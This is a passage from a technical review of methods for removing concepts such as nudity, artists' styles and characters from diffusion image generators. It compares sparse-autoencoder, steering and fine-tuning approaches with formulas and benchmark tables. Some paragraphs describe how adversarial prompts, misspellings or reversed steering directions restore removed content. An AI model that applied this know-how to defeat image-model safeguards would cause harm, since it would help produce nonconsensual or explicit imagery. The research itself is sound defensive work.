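The claim holds up well on styles. SAeUron averages 97.9 percent over the three accuracies, compared with 91.2 percent for ESD, the second-best method. It removes slightly less than ESD and UCE but preserves much more. On objects, it averages 83.7 percent, more than ten points behind SalUn. Removing an object with SAeUron also spoils the style in almost a quarter of images.

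Cywiński and Deja copied the other methods' scores from the benchmark and ran only SAeUron themselves. They also trained its autoencoder on images of every style and object in the test, although with different prompts.

SAeUron did better than its competitors when Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another. Each removal only adds a feature to the list of suppressed features, so earlier edits don't need retraining. Objects seem to be harder here too, since SAeUron's retention collapsed in a later test that removed five objects in a row.

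The UnlearnDiffAtk attack hardly reduced SAeUron's unlearning accuracy on styles but reduced it sharply on objects. Cywiński and Deja argue that most of these attacks didn't really succeed. They say SAeUron leaves nothing recognisable in the object's place, so the classifier guesses more or less at random and sometimes names the target. As evidence, they report that attacks counted as successful raised the CLIP similarity between the images and the target's name only from 0.233 to 0.240.

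### Styles the autoencoder has not seen

In principle, one autoencoder can be used to remove any number of concepts. Cywiński and Deja tested this by training one on 25 of 50 styles, chosen at random, and then trying to remove all 50.

| Style being removed | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen in training | 99.76 | 99.23 | 98.48 |
| Not seen in training | 51.00 | 67.38 | 98.36 |

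For unseen styles, removal worked only about half the time and also spoiled a third of the images in other styles. The autoencoder probably has no separate feature for such a style, so the best-scoring feature is one that several styles share. Removing a new concept reliably would require retraining the autoencoder, which took 28 hours for the object block and 59 for the style block on one graphics card.

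### Good detectors, poor controls

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues published the main criticism in June 2026, in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They agree that SAE features find concepts accurately but argue that steering with them breaks the image. The criticism also applies to SAEmnesia, a successor to SAeUron that three of the five researchers had worked on.

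They first compared activations with and without steering while removing objects. At SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6 percent of the steered values fell outside the range of the original ones. The lengths of the activation vectors, normally around 100, sometimes reached 1,000. The following layers had never received such inputs in training, so there is no reason to expect their outputs to be sensible. The worked example above shows how a large negative factor could push activations this far out of range.

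Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron omits the reconstruction error that Cywiński and Deja add back. If Cassano and colleagues also omitted it from their code, some of the damage would come from imperfect reconstruction rather than from steering.

The damage is easy to see in the images. Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to flag pictures with blank patches, ghostly silhouettes or large areas of uniform colour. It flagged 2 percent of images from the unedited model, 57 percent from SAeUron and 49.8 percent from SAEmnesia. When SAeUron was used to remove birds, the figure was 98 percent.

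Eighteen people then judged 150 of the images. They found artifacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's images, while the vision-language model had flagged only 39.5 percent of the same images, so the automatic figures may understate how common artifacts are.

None of this affects unlearning accuracy, because a grey blob counts as an image without a bird. In a separate test on nudity, SAEmnesia reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 743 to 47, but 98 percent of the resulting images had artifacts.

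Cassano and colleagues' remedy, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the features only to find the target. It marks every position where a selected feature is above its average, along with the positions next to it. Each marked position then receives the activation vector of a randomly chosen unmarked position from the same image:

$$\tilde x_p=\begin{cases}x_q,\quad q\text{ random and unmarked}, & \text{if } p\text{ is marked},\\ x_p, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

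If a dog stands in a meadow, the dog's positions now hold vectors from the grass and sky. The model produced these vectors, so none has an unusual size, and there is no multiplier to tune.

Unlearning accuracy with SAeUron's features was 85.4 percent with the marked border and 49.1 percent without it. Information about an object evidently spreads into the positions around it.

PER reduced the artifact rate from 57 to 16.3 percent with SAeUron's features and from 49.8 to 15.5 percent with SAEmnesia's. It helped little with dogs, where 52.9 percent of images still had artifacts. In a second study, 26 people compared pairs of images from SAEmnesia with and without PER. They preferred the PER version in 885 judgments and the version without it in 42, but called both images bad in 231.

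Cassano and colleagues tested PER on objects and nudity. It probably wouldn't work for styles, because a style covers the whole picture and leaves few unmarked positions to copy from. When every position is marked, PER fills them all with random noise.

### Training features to separate concepts

Another way to improve SAeUron is to train better features. SAEmnesia uses concept labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature, because an ordinary SAE may spread one object over many features. It then suppresses that feature with a negative multiplier, as SAeUron does.

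*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, first published May 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which two concepts share a feature. An SAE that has to describe an image with 32 features is likely to use one for whatever dogs and bears have in common, and suppressing that feature harms both concepts. The paper's method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the overall patterns of features to differ between concepts.

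To do this, it averages the feature values over the image, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's word, and scales the result to a vector $u_i$ of length one. It then adds a contrastive loss to the reconstruction loss:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\frac1{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples in the batch, $P(i)$ contains the other samples of the same concept, and $\tau=0.07$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar vectors. If a batch has two dog samples with a similarity of 0.9 and one bear sample with a similarity of 0.8 to the first dog, the fraction for that dog is about 0.81. If training lowers the bear's similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.997 and the loss falls to nearly zero.

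Kim and colleagues also added a nonlinear layer to the encoder. In a smaller experiment, the ordinary SAE reached an unlearning accuracy of 58.1 percent on objects. The contrastive loss alone raised this to 83.8 percent, and the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.6 percent. With both changes, accuracy was 95.6 percent and no two objects shared a selected feature.

The next table compares these methods on UnlearnCanvas objects. SAEParate's figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the rest come from Cassano and colleagues. G-SAE is another supervised autoencoder, which Cassano and colleagues adapted from language models.

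| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Artifacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | – |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron with PER | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia with PER | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE with PER | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |
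| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | – |

The two best SAE methods now remove objects more reliably than SalUn, but their averages are only about one point higher. Comparisons with SAeUron are less certain because Kim and colleagues report much better retention for it than Cassano and colleagues do. There was less to gain on styles, where Kim and colleagues report unlearning accuracies of 99.6 percent for SAEParate, 96.6 for SAEmnesia and 95.8 for SAeUron, with retention above 98 percent for all three.

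SAEParate has a much larger lead when the target is a combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, and the model should still draw dogs in other styles and other subjects in Cartoon style. It averaged 94.5 percent across four measures of removal and retention, compared with 65.7 for SalUn, 56.9 for SAeUron and 51.6 for SAEmnesia. However, Kim and colleagues trained a special autoencoder for this test, drawing at least a fifth of every training batch from the 50 combinations they would later remove. The result shows that features can separate combinations specifically targeted in training, but it doesn't show that the method can remove any combination on request.

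Better features didn't solve the problem of adversarial attacks on object unlearning. UnlearnDiffAtk reduced unlearning accuracy from 94.9 to 49.7 percent for SAEParate and from 83.7 to 34.2 percent for SAeUron. Ring-A-Bell had almost no effect on either. SAEParate still steers with negative multipliers, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure artifact rates, so it isn't clear whether its images have the same blank patches.

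### Writing the correction into the weights

All of these methods keep the autoencoder running during generation, and anyone with the model files can leave it out. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, published in October 2026, use the autoencoder only to prepare training data. They search four cross-attention blocks for the one with the highest-scoring feature for the target, suppress the relevant features there and decode the result. This gives a corrected output $y$ for each recorded block input $v$. They then fine-tune that one block, $f_\theta$, with the loss

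$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(v)-y\rVert^2\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(v)-y\rVert^2\right].$$

For prompts without the target, $y$ is the block's original output. Training needs only the recorded inputs and outputs, so the model doesn't have to generate images during training. The autoencoder isn't needed afterwards.

Xiahou and colleagues used a different benchmark, EvalIGMU, so their scores can't be ranked with the UnlearnCanvas scores above. They tested the removal of nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, mainly on SDXL-Turbo, a newer model that can generate an image in a single step. On that model, the classifier failed to find the target in an average of 80.0 percent of images from their method, Concept Acupuncturist, and 43.7 percent of SAeUron's. It also failed in 17.8 percent of the unedited model's images, largely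 because it missed Van Gogh's style in more than half of the Van Gogh images. Parachutes were the hardest target, and Concept Acupuncturist removed them only 45.6 percent of the time.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron had a slightly higher removal rate than Concept Acupuncturist (97.4 against 95.4 percent). But its FID on prompts without the target, measured against the original model's images, was 267, compared with 82 for Concept Acupuncturist and 87 for ESD. SAeUron apparently ruined unrelated images too. This fits the artifacts that Cassano and colleagues found, but a badly chosen multiplier could also explain the damage.

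Concept Acupuncturist may share part of this problem, because its training targets come from the same kind of steering, with a factor of $-8$ for nudity. Xiahou and colleagues found that strong suppression distorted images and that removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person.

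## Subtracting a concept direction from activations: CASteer and RASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations on prompts with and without the target concept, takes the average difference as the concept's direction, and subtracts that direction during generation. It needs no autoencoder, whereas SAeUron's two took more than three days to train. *RASteer* adds protection for concepts that should be kept. CASteer and RASteer build on older methods that subtract a concept from other parts of the process, such as the noise prediction or the prompt's embedding.

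### Earlier methods: Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the noise prediction away from a text that lists unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues used a single list of 20 entries, including "violence", "nudity" and "theft". An operator can change what the model suppresses by editing this list.

SLD has four strength settings. The weakest removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two strongest produce something closer to a dress. On I2P, Q16 or NudeNet flagged 39 percent of the unedited model's images. With SLD, the share fell to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent, from the weakest setting to the strongest. An ordinary negative prompt reduced it to 18 percent, so SLD clearly beat it only at the two strongest settings. The 9 percent result is hard to interpret because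 it is about the same as the classifiers' false positive rate.

Stronger settings also changed ordinary images more. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 at the strongest setting. But in a user study, about 63 percent of participants judged SLD's images at least as good as the originals at every setting.

*SAFREE* (2024) projects the prompt's embedding away from the subspace spanned by the embeddings of unsafe words. It needs no training and also works on video generators. It reduced unsafe outputs by 48 percent on SDXL and 47 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.

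### CASteer: a direction from paired prompts

CASteer modifies the outputs of the cross-attention layers. To find the direction for Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). For nudity they used 210 pairs, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". The images generated from each pair start from the same noise, so they differ mainly in the target concept.

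In this section, $c$ stands for the vector that a cross-attention layer outputs at one image position. CASteer averages these vectors over all positions and prompts, separately for the prompts with the target ($\bar c^{+}$) and without it ($\bar c^{-}$). The direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

$$f=\frac{\bar c^{+}-\bar c^{-}}{\lVert\bar c^{+}-\bar c^{-}\rVert}.$$

Each layer has its own $f$ at each denoising step. During generation, CASteer replaces every $c$ with

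$$c'=c-\beta\max(f\cdot c,\,0)\,f.$$

The dot product $f\cdot c$ measures how far the activation points in the target's direction. The formula removes that component when $\beta=1$ and reverses it at the default $\beta=2$. Reversal leaves the activation's length and its components perpendicular to $f$ unchanged, so it can't produce the oversized activations that Cassano and colleagues found with SAeUron.

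The maximum restricts the edit to positions where the dot product is positive. Without it, the edit would push a position with a component of $-1$ towards the target, to $+1$. In Gaintseva and colleagues' I2P test, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 12 with CASteer without the maximum, and 7 with the maximum included.

Making the subtraction proportional to the dot product also matters. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a constant amount of $f$ everywhere, Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 78.5 to 72.8, while normal CASteer lowered it to 48.5. Constant subtraction for nudity raised FID on COCO captions to about 55, while normal CASteer scored 13.02, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.04.

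CASteer also removed artists' styles more thoroughly than SAFREE. Gaintseva and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether images were in the requested artist's style. It recognised Van Gogh's style in 95 percent of the unedited model's images, 35 percent of SAFREE's and 25 percent of CASteer's. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, the figures were 80, 40 and 5 percent.

CASteer can remove a concept that the prompt doesn't name. In a user study, participants compared images from CASteer and SPM, both set to remove Mickey Mouse, for prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". In 84 percent of 185 judgments, participants saw less of Mickey in CASteer's image, and in 2 percent they saw less of him in SPM's. In the rest, they thought both methods had removed him completely.

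CASteer was much less effective against all seven I2P categories at once. The share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9 to 25.6 percent, which was still the best overall result in the comparison, though SLD did better on hate and harassment. For this test, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the categories' directions into one. If the seven directions were perpendicular, their average, rescaled to length one, would have a dot product of only $1/\sqrt7$ with each. At $\beta=2$, the edit would then remove just $2/7$ of an activation along one of them instead of reversing it. Real categories surely overlap, which makes the loss smaller, but averaging probably still weakens the edit. The paper also describes making the directions perpendicular and applying them one after another.

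### RASteer: keeping what the target shares with other concepts

Gaintseva and colleagues show heat maps in which the dot product with Snoopy's direction is high on Snoopy and low on Pikachu or a dog. Wu and colleagues, who developed RASteer, found much weaker separation. In their measurements, CASteer's rule changed 65 percent of the activations from retained concepts and missed 21 percent of those from the target. In one example, removing Sonic the Hedgehog turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. Raising the threshold above zero would spare more retained concepts but miss more of the target.

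The cause is the same as with ESD, whose loss also pushes the model away from the cartoon look that Snoopy shares with SpongeBob. RASteer therefore removes part of what the target shares with the retained concepts from the direction itself. It first computes a direction for each retained concept from paired prompts, as CASteer does for the target. A singular value decomposition then turns these directions into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ that span the same space, called the retain subspace. The overlap between the target's direction and this subspace is

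$$o=\sum_i(u_i\cdot f)^2,$$

which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if $f$ lies entirely inside the subspace. RASteer removes a fraction $\lambda=1-o$ of the shared part and rescales the result to length one:

$$d=\frac{f-\lambda\sum_i(u_i\cdot f)\,u_i}{\left\lVert f-\lambda\sum_i(u_i\cdot f)\,u_i\right\rVert}.$$

Generation then follows CASteer's rule with $d$ in place of $f$.

Suppose activations have two numbers, $\beta=2$, the target's direction is $f=(0.6,0.8)$ and the only retained direction is $(1,0)$. A retained concept produces the activation $(2,0)$. Its dot product with $f$ is $1.2$, so CASteer moves it to

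$$(2,0)-2\cdot1.2\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(0.56,-1.92).$$

Almost three quarters of the retained concept's own component is gone. For RASteer, the overlap is $0.6^2=0.36$, so $\lambda=0.64$. Removing 64 percent of the shared part changes $f$ to $(0.216,0.8)$, which rescales to $d\approx(0.26,0.97)$. The dot product of $d$ with the retained activation is now only about $0.52$, and the activation moves to about $(1.73,-1.01)$.

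Removing the shared part completely would leave the retained activation unchanged but weaken concept removal. The next table shows this weaker removal for a target activation of $(1.2,1.6)$, which has a component of $2$ along $f$.

| Direction | Retained activation after the edit | Target activation after the edit | Target's component along $f$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CASteer, $(0.6,0.8)$ | (0.56, −1.92) | (−1.20, −1.60) | −2.00 |
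| RASteer, $(0.26,0.97)$ | (1.73, −1.01) | (0.23, −1.99) | −1.45 |
| Shared part fully removed, $(0,1)$ | (2.00, 0.00) | (1.20, −1.60) | −0.56 |

Wu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in images. With the shared part fully removed, Snoopy stayed recognisable when he was the target.

Because $\lambda=1-o$, RASteer removes less of the shared part from the direction when the target is more similar to the retained concepts, so it protects the closest neighbours least. If the overlap in the example were $0.81$, CASteer would move the retained activation by a distance of $3.6$ and RASteer by $3.4$. At an overlap of $0.36$, the distances are $2.4$ and about $1.0$. Wu and colleagues accept this weaker protection because a direction with little left outside the retain subspace would otherwise point far away from the target.

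### The steering methods in the 2026 rerun

Wu and colleagues ran SAeUron and CASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same pipeline as ESD and the closed-form edits. The table shows NudeNet detections on I2P, LPIPS on COCO captions after nudity removal, and CLIP recognition rates in percent.

| Test | Unedited | SAeUron | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity removed: body parts on I2P | 612 | 372 | 24 | 13 |
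| Nudity removed: LPIPS on COCO | – | 0.359 | 0.351 | 0.304 |
| Snoopy removed: **Snoopy** | 98.3 | 72.5 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Snoopy removed: Mickey Mouse | 99.6 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| Snoopy removed: SpongeBob | 99.6 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Van Gogh removed: **Van Gogh** | 99.6 | 98.8 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| Van Gogh removed: Picasso | 99.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| Van Gogh removed: Rembrandt | 96.2 | 94.6 | 91.7 | 97.1 |

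In the rerun, CASteer and RASteer left far fewer nudity detections than the best weight edit, RECE, which left 83. Male nudity was again the exception. NudeNet detected male genitalia 7 times in the unedited model's images, 8 times in CASteer's and 5 times in RASteer's. In Gaintseva and colleagues' own test, however, the count fell from 10 to 1.

RASteer's advantage over CASteer is clearest for Snoopy, where it removed more of the target and did less damage to other characters. Recognition rates understate the damage to other characters. After CASteer removed Snoopy, CLIP still recognised Mickey Mouse in 94.6 percent of Mickey images, but their FID relative to the original model's images was 180, compared with 159 for ESD-x and 82 for RASteer. For Van Gogh, the two steering methods removed the target about equally well, and RASteer's main advantage was that it did less damage to other painters'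 styles.

CASteer's 35.0 percent for Snoopy may overstate how much of the character remained, because a CLIP classifier may well label an ordinary white cartoon dog as Snoopy. In Gaintseva and colleagues' user study, people saw Snoopy in only 3.3 percent of CASteer's images. SAeUron's result varied even more between papers, with 372 nudity detections in the rerun and 18 in Gaintseva and colleagues' comparison.

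RASteer needs a list of concepts to protect, and in the character and style tests Wu and colleagues appear to have measured retention on the same concepts they listed. CASteer has no such list, so its disadvantage on Mickey Mouse matters to an operator who knows which characters to protect, but the test doesn't show how RASteer treats unlisted characters. RASteer's lower LPIPS on COCO captions is some evidence that it also changes unrelated images less.

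RASteer worked well for removing several concepts at once. When Wu and colleagues used it to remove Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together, CLIP detected Snoopy in 13.3 percent of images, Mickey Mouse in 34.2 percent and SpongeBob in 5.4 percent. It still detected Pikachu, which was not targeted, in 99.6 percent. ESD-u did much worse at both removal and retention in the same test.

The factor $\beta$ sets the balance between removal and damage. Wu and colleagues varied it from 1.5 to 4:

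- **Removal:** recognition of the removed character fell from 29.5 to 7.9 percent, and of the removed style from 38.2 to 1.7 percent.
- **Retention:** recognition of retained characters fell only from 99.3 to 98.1 percent, but that of retained styles fell from 99.0 to 93.3 percent.
- **Nudity:** detections on I2P reached a minimum of 4 at $\beta=3$ and rose again to 16 at $\beta=4$.

The rise at the end may come from activations outside the normal range. Any $\beta$ above 2 makes the changed vectors longer. For example, at $\beta=4$ a component of 2 becomes $-6$. Gaintseva and colleagues also found that image quality on Stable Diffusion 1.4 got worse when $\beta$ exceeded 2, although values up to 4 were usable on SDXL.

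RASteer's lead was less consistent on other base models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CASteer removed Van Gogh's style slightly more often, leaving it in 35.0 percent of images compared with 39.6 percent for RASteer. On version 2.1, RASteer left Snoopy in 17.5 percent of images and CASteer left him in 44.6 percent, but removing Van Gogh's style lowered the recognition rate for Hokusai's style from 100 to 91.7 percent with RASteer and to 96.7 percent with CASteer. Wu and colleagues used $\beta=3$ for RASteer on version 2.1 and SDXL, but ran the other methods with default settings, which for CASteer means $\beta=2$. RASteer's stronger steering could therefore explain part of both differences on version 2.1.

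Wu and colleagues name three limits of their method: they tested it only on the Stable Diffusion family, it can harm concepts that the list represents poorly, and it can do little when the target lies close to the retain subspace. Their example images also contain face-like remnants and odd textures where Snoopy used to be. They didn't measure how common these artifacts are, which would have been useful given the findings on SAeUron.

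### Replacing activations or editing the prompt's embedding

Subtraction doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the target. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces activations with values from a harmless prompt, which therefore has much the same role as an anchor concept. It makes this replacement in the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately after attention has combined information from the prompt and the rest of the image.

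ActErase first runs the model on a prompt with the target and on a harmless one. From the activations and the layer's weights, it computes an importance score for each entry. It selects the entries that matter for the harmless prompt but matter more for the target prompt. If $M$ is 1 for the selected entries and 0 elsewhere, the new activation is

$$x'=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x,$$

where $x_{\text{avg}}$ is the average activation recorded for the harmless prompts. CASteer measures the target afresh at every position, but this mask comes from the prepared prompts and stays the same for new ones. To remove several concepts, ActErase combines their masks and averages the replacement values where masks overlap.

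In Sun and colleagues' I2P test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, nudity detections fell from 665 to 6, compared with 9 for STEREO and 123 for ESD. FID on COCO captions improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, but the CLIP score fell from 31.38 to 30.42, meaning the images matched their captions less well. The CLIP score fell less with ESD and UCE. Four kinds of attack on the prompt, including Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, almost never brought nudity back. These did not include attacks through learned embeddings or the starting noise.

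Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, return to SAFREE's idea of changing the prompt's embedding. They argue that changing selected tokens isn't enough because, as MACE's designers also found, the other tokens carry the concept too. Semantic Surgery therefore subtracts the concept from the embedding of the entire prompt:

$$e'=e-\hat\rho\,(e_{\text{target}}-e_{\text{empty}}),\qquad \hat\rho=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha-h}{\gamma}\right).$$

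The prompt's embedding is $e$, the embeddings of the target's name and the empty prompt are $e_{\text{target}}$ and $e_{\text{empty}}$, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the direction being subtracted. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this similarity into $\hat\rho$, an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether the prompt contains the target. For example, with a threshold $h$ of $0.20$ and $\gamma=0.02$, a similarity of $0.26$ gives $\hat\rho\approx0.95$ and nearly the full subtraction, while $0.14$ gives about $0.05$ and leaves the prompt almost unchanged. An operator can also use $\hat\rho$ to flag prompts that ask for the target.

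If a prompt contains several targets, subtracting them separately can remove too much. Gulls and sparrows are both birds, so two subtractions would remove "bird" twice. Xiong and colleagues instead encode the detected targets as one text, such as "gull, sparrow", and subtract that once.

Even when the embedding no longer contains the target concept, the model may still add it to the image, so Semantic Surgery has an optional second pass. If an image detector finds the target, the method generates the image again with a stronger subtraction. Xiong and colleagues report only one remaining detection of explicit content in their nudity test. If they used the second pass there, the detector accounts for part of this result, and the method is then close to a safety checker that regenerates images instead of withholding them.

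### Reversible edits and control of the model

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can store one model and a set of steering directions for each concept, then load the directions that a particular customer or country requires. If removing a concept harms other images, the company can restore the original behaviour exactly by deleting that concept's directions. Undoing an ESD edit requires restoring a saved copy of the old weights, and undoing one of several successive edits may require repeating the others.

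CASteer needs no training, but its directions must be computed in advance. For SDXL, this took 7 minutes for a character and 28 minutes for nudity on a V100 graphics card, even though Gaintseva and colleagues used SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one denoising step. UCE computes its edit in about a second. During generation, CASteer adds little computation, only a dot product and a subtraction at each position. SLD adds more because it makes a third prediction at each step.

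If a model's weights are openly released, users can leave the steering out, and the directions can help them generate the content that steering was meant to remove. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing SLD's guidance would produce a model that generates mainly inappropriate images. Gaintseva and colleagues show that their vectors can add concepts as well as remove them, so an operator who publishes the direction for nudity also gives users a way to generate it.

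Gaintseva and colleagues do offer a way to write CASteer into the weights. In SDXL, each cross-attention block ends with multiplication by a matrix $W$. If the block uses the same direction at every denoising step and the rule omits the maximum, the edit is also a matrix multiplication, and the two combine into

$$W'=(I-\beta ff^{\top})W.$$

The result is a closed-form weight edit that adds no computation during generation. But at $\beta=2$ it is easy to undo, because reversing a component twice restores it. Anyone who knows $f$, or can estimate it by running paired prompts through the edited model, can recover $W$ by multiplying by the same factor again. At $\beta=1$ the edit deletes the component from the matrix, though it removes the concept less strongly and further training could restore the component.

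Steering is therefore best suited to hosted services, where the main threat is adversarial prompts such as those from Ring-A-Bell. Wu and colleagues did not test CASteer or RASteer against such prompts, and the I2P prompts were not optimised to defeat a particular defence.

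## Removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Nearly all the results so far come from the first generation of Stable Diffusion and other models with a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3, from Stability AI, and FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer instead. The one in FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters. *GEM* (2026) notes that erasure research has struggled to keep up with this change. Some older methods work on these models with small adjustments, but others were designed to edit a part of the network that the new models don't have.

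### What the new models changed

Flow matching changes what the network predicts. During training, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent $z_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $v$ along that line:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-z_0,$$

with $t$ running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Zhang and colleagues, who developed double projections, left ESD out of their FLUX tests because it works on predicted noise. This obstacle is smaller than it sounds. The two equations together give $\epsilon=z_t+(1-t)\,v$, so

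$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)=(1-t)\left(v_\theta(z_t,c)-v_\theta(z_t)\right).$$

Adding a prompt changes the model's prediction in the same direction whether the model predicts noise or velocity, and only the size of the change differs. ESD's loss can therefore also train flow-matching models, which predict velocity.

Joint attention causes more trouble. The transformer handles the prompt and the image as two sequences of tokens and lets all of them attend to one another:

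$$Q=[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{image}}],\qquad K=[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}],\qquad V=[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{image}}].$$

FLUX has 19 "double-stream" blocks, which process text and image with separate weights, and additional "single-stream" blocks, which use the same weights for both. Neither kind contains a cross-attention layer, so CASteer has no cross-attention outputs to steer. UCE's closed-form edit relies on every cross-attention layer receiving the same text embedding at every step. In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block and depend on the image and the denoising step, so a closed-form edit deep in the network has no fixed input to work with.

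In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried a simple alternative on FLUX, setting all attention to the target concept's tokens to zero. This removed the concept from plain prompts, but misspelling "Nike" as "Nikke" brought it back.

The text encoders also changed. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders and T5, a language model that Fan, Jiang and colleagues describe as better suited to sentences than to single words. FLUX takes its token vectors from T5 and a single summary vector for the whole prompt from CLIP. Replacing the CLIP encoder with an edited one, as AdvUnlearn does in Stable Diffusion 1.4, would not change the information that comes through T5. T5's word vectors are also unreliable for finding related concepts. When Fan, Jiang and colleagues searched its vocabulary for the closest words to "nude", they got "lean", "deer" and "girl". A T5 prompt embedding also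 has about 18 times as many numbers as a CLIP one, so searching for adversarial prompts during training takes much more computation.

The last change is guidance distillation. FLUX.1 [schnell], the fast version of FLUX, generates an image in four steps and was trained to imitate guided predictions directly, at a fixed strength. The sampler therefore no longer combines predictions with and without the prompt, which is the step that SLD and negative prompts modify. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes this as a significant problem for ESD and similar methods. One can still compute the difference between the two predictions, but the model no longer uses it as ESD's derivation assumes.

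### EraseAnything: fine-tuning for FLUX

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented *EraseAnything* as the first concept-removal method developed specifically for flow-based models. It trains a LoRA with separate losses for removing the target concept and preserving others. *FlowErase-RL* describes the training as alternating between these two goals.

The removal part combines ESD's loss, applied to velocities, with a penalty similar to MACE's on the attention that the target's tokens receive. This penalty could make the model learn a fixed position in the prompt, so the training shuffles the word order.

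The preservation part first keeps the velocities for retained concepts close to their original values. A second loss compares attention maps. GPT-4o proposes three unrelated concepts, a dictionary tool supplies a synonym of the target, and the model processes the same prompt with each word in turn. If $F_e$, $F_k$ and $F_{\text{syn}}$ are the attention features of the target, the unrelated concepts and the synonym, the loss is

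$$L_{\text{rsc}}=\log\frac{\sum_k\exp(F_e\cdot F_k/\tau)}{\exp(F_e\cdot F_{\text{syn}}/\tau)}.$$

The stated aim is to make "nude" behave like an unrelated word and unlike "naked", but minimising the formula as printed does the opposite. With $\tau=0.07$, a similarity of 0.2 to one unrelated concept and 0.9 to the synonym gives a loss of $-10$. Swapping the two similarities, which is the desired outcome, raises the loss to $+10$. The code presumably uses the inverse fraction, since both *FlowErase-RL* and *EraseAnything++* print the formula this way.

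*EraseAnything++*, by some of the same researchers, keeps these losses and changes how they are balanced. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the removal and preservation losses. The ideal update direction is

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how much preservation may suffer per step. Suppose $g_e=(2,0)$ and $g_p=(-1,1)$. Following $g_e$ alone would increase the preservation loss. With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives $\lambda=1$ and $d=(1,1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_p$ and so leaves that loss unchanged for a small step. With $\varepsilon=1$, it gives $d=(1.5,0.5)$, which removes the target faster and accepts a little damage. To avoid computing two gradients, the method estimates $\lambda$ from how much the preservation loss has just risen or fallen.

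Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested nudity removal on FLUX.1 [dev], the slower open version of FLUX, using the I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector. They calculated FID and CLIP scores on images generated from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Exposed body parts | Of these, female breasts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 605 | 152 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 138 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
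| ESD-u | 312 | 69 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| SalUn | 208 | 29 | 22.84 | 28.96 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 23 | 22.37 | 29.13 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 41 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 31 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| UCE | 173 | 34 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

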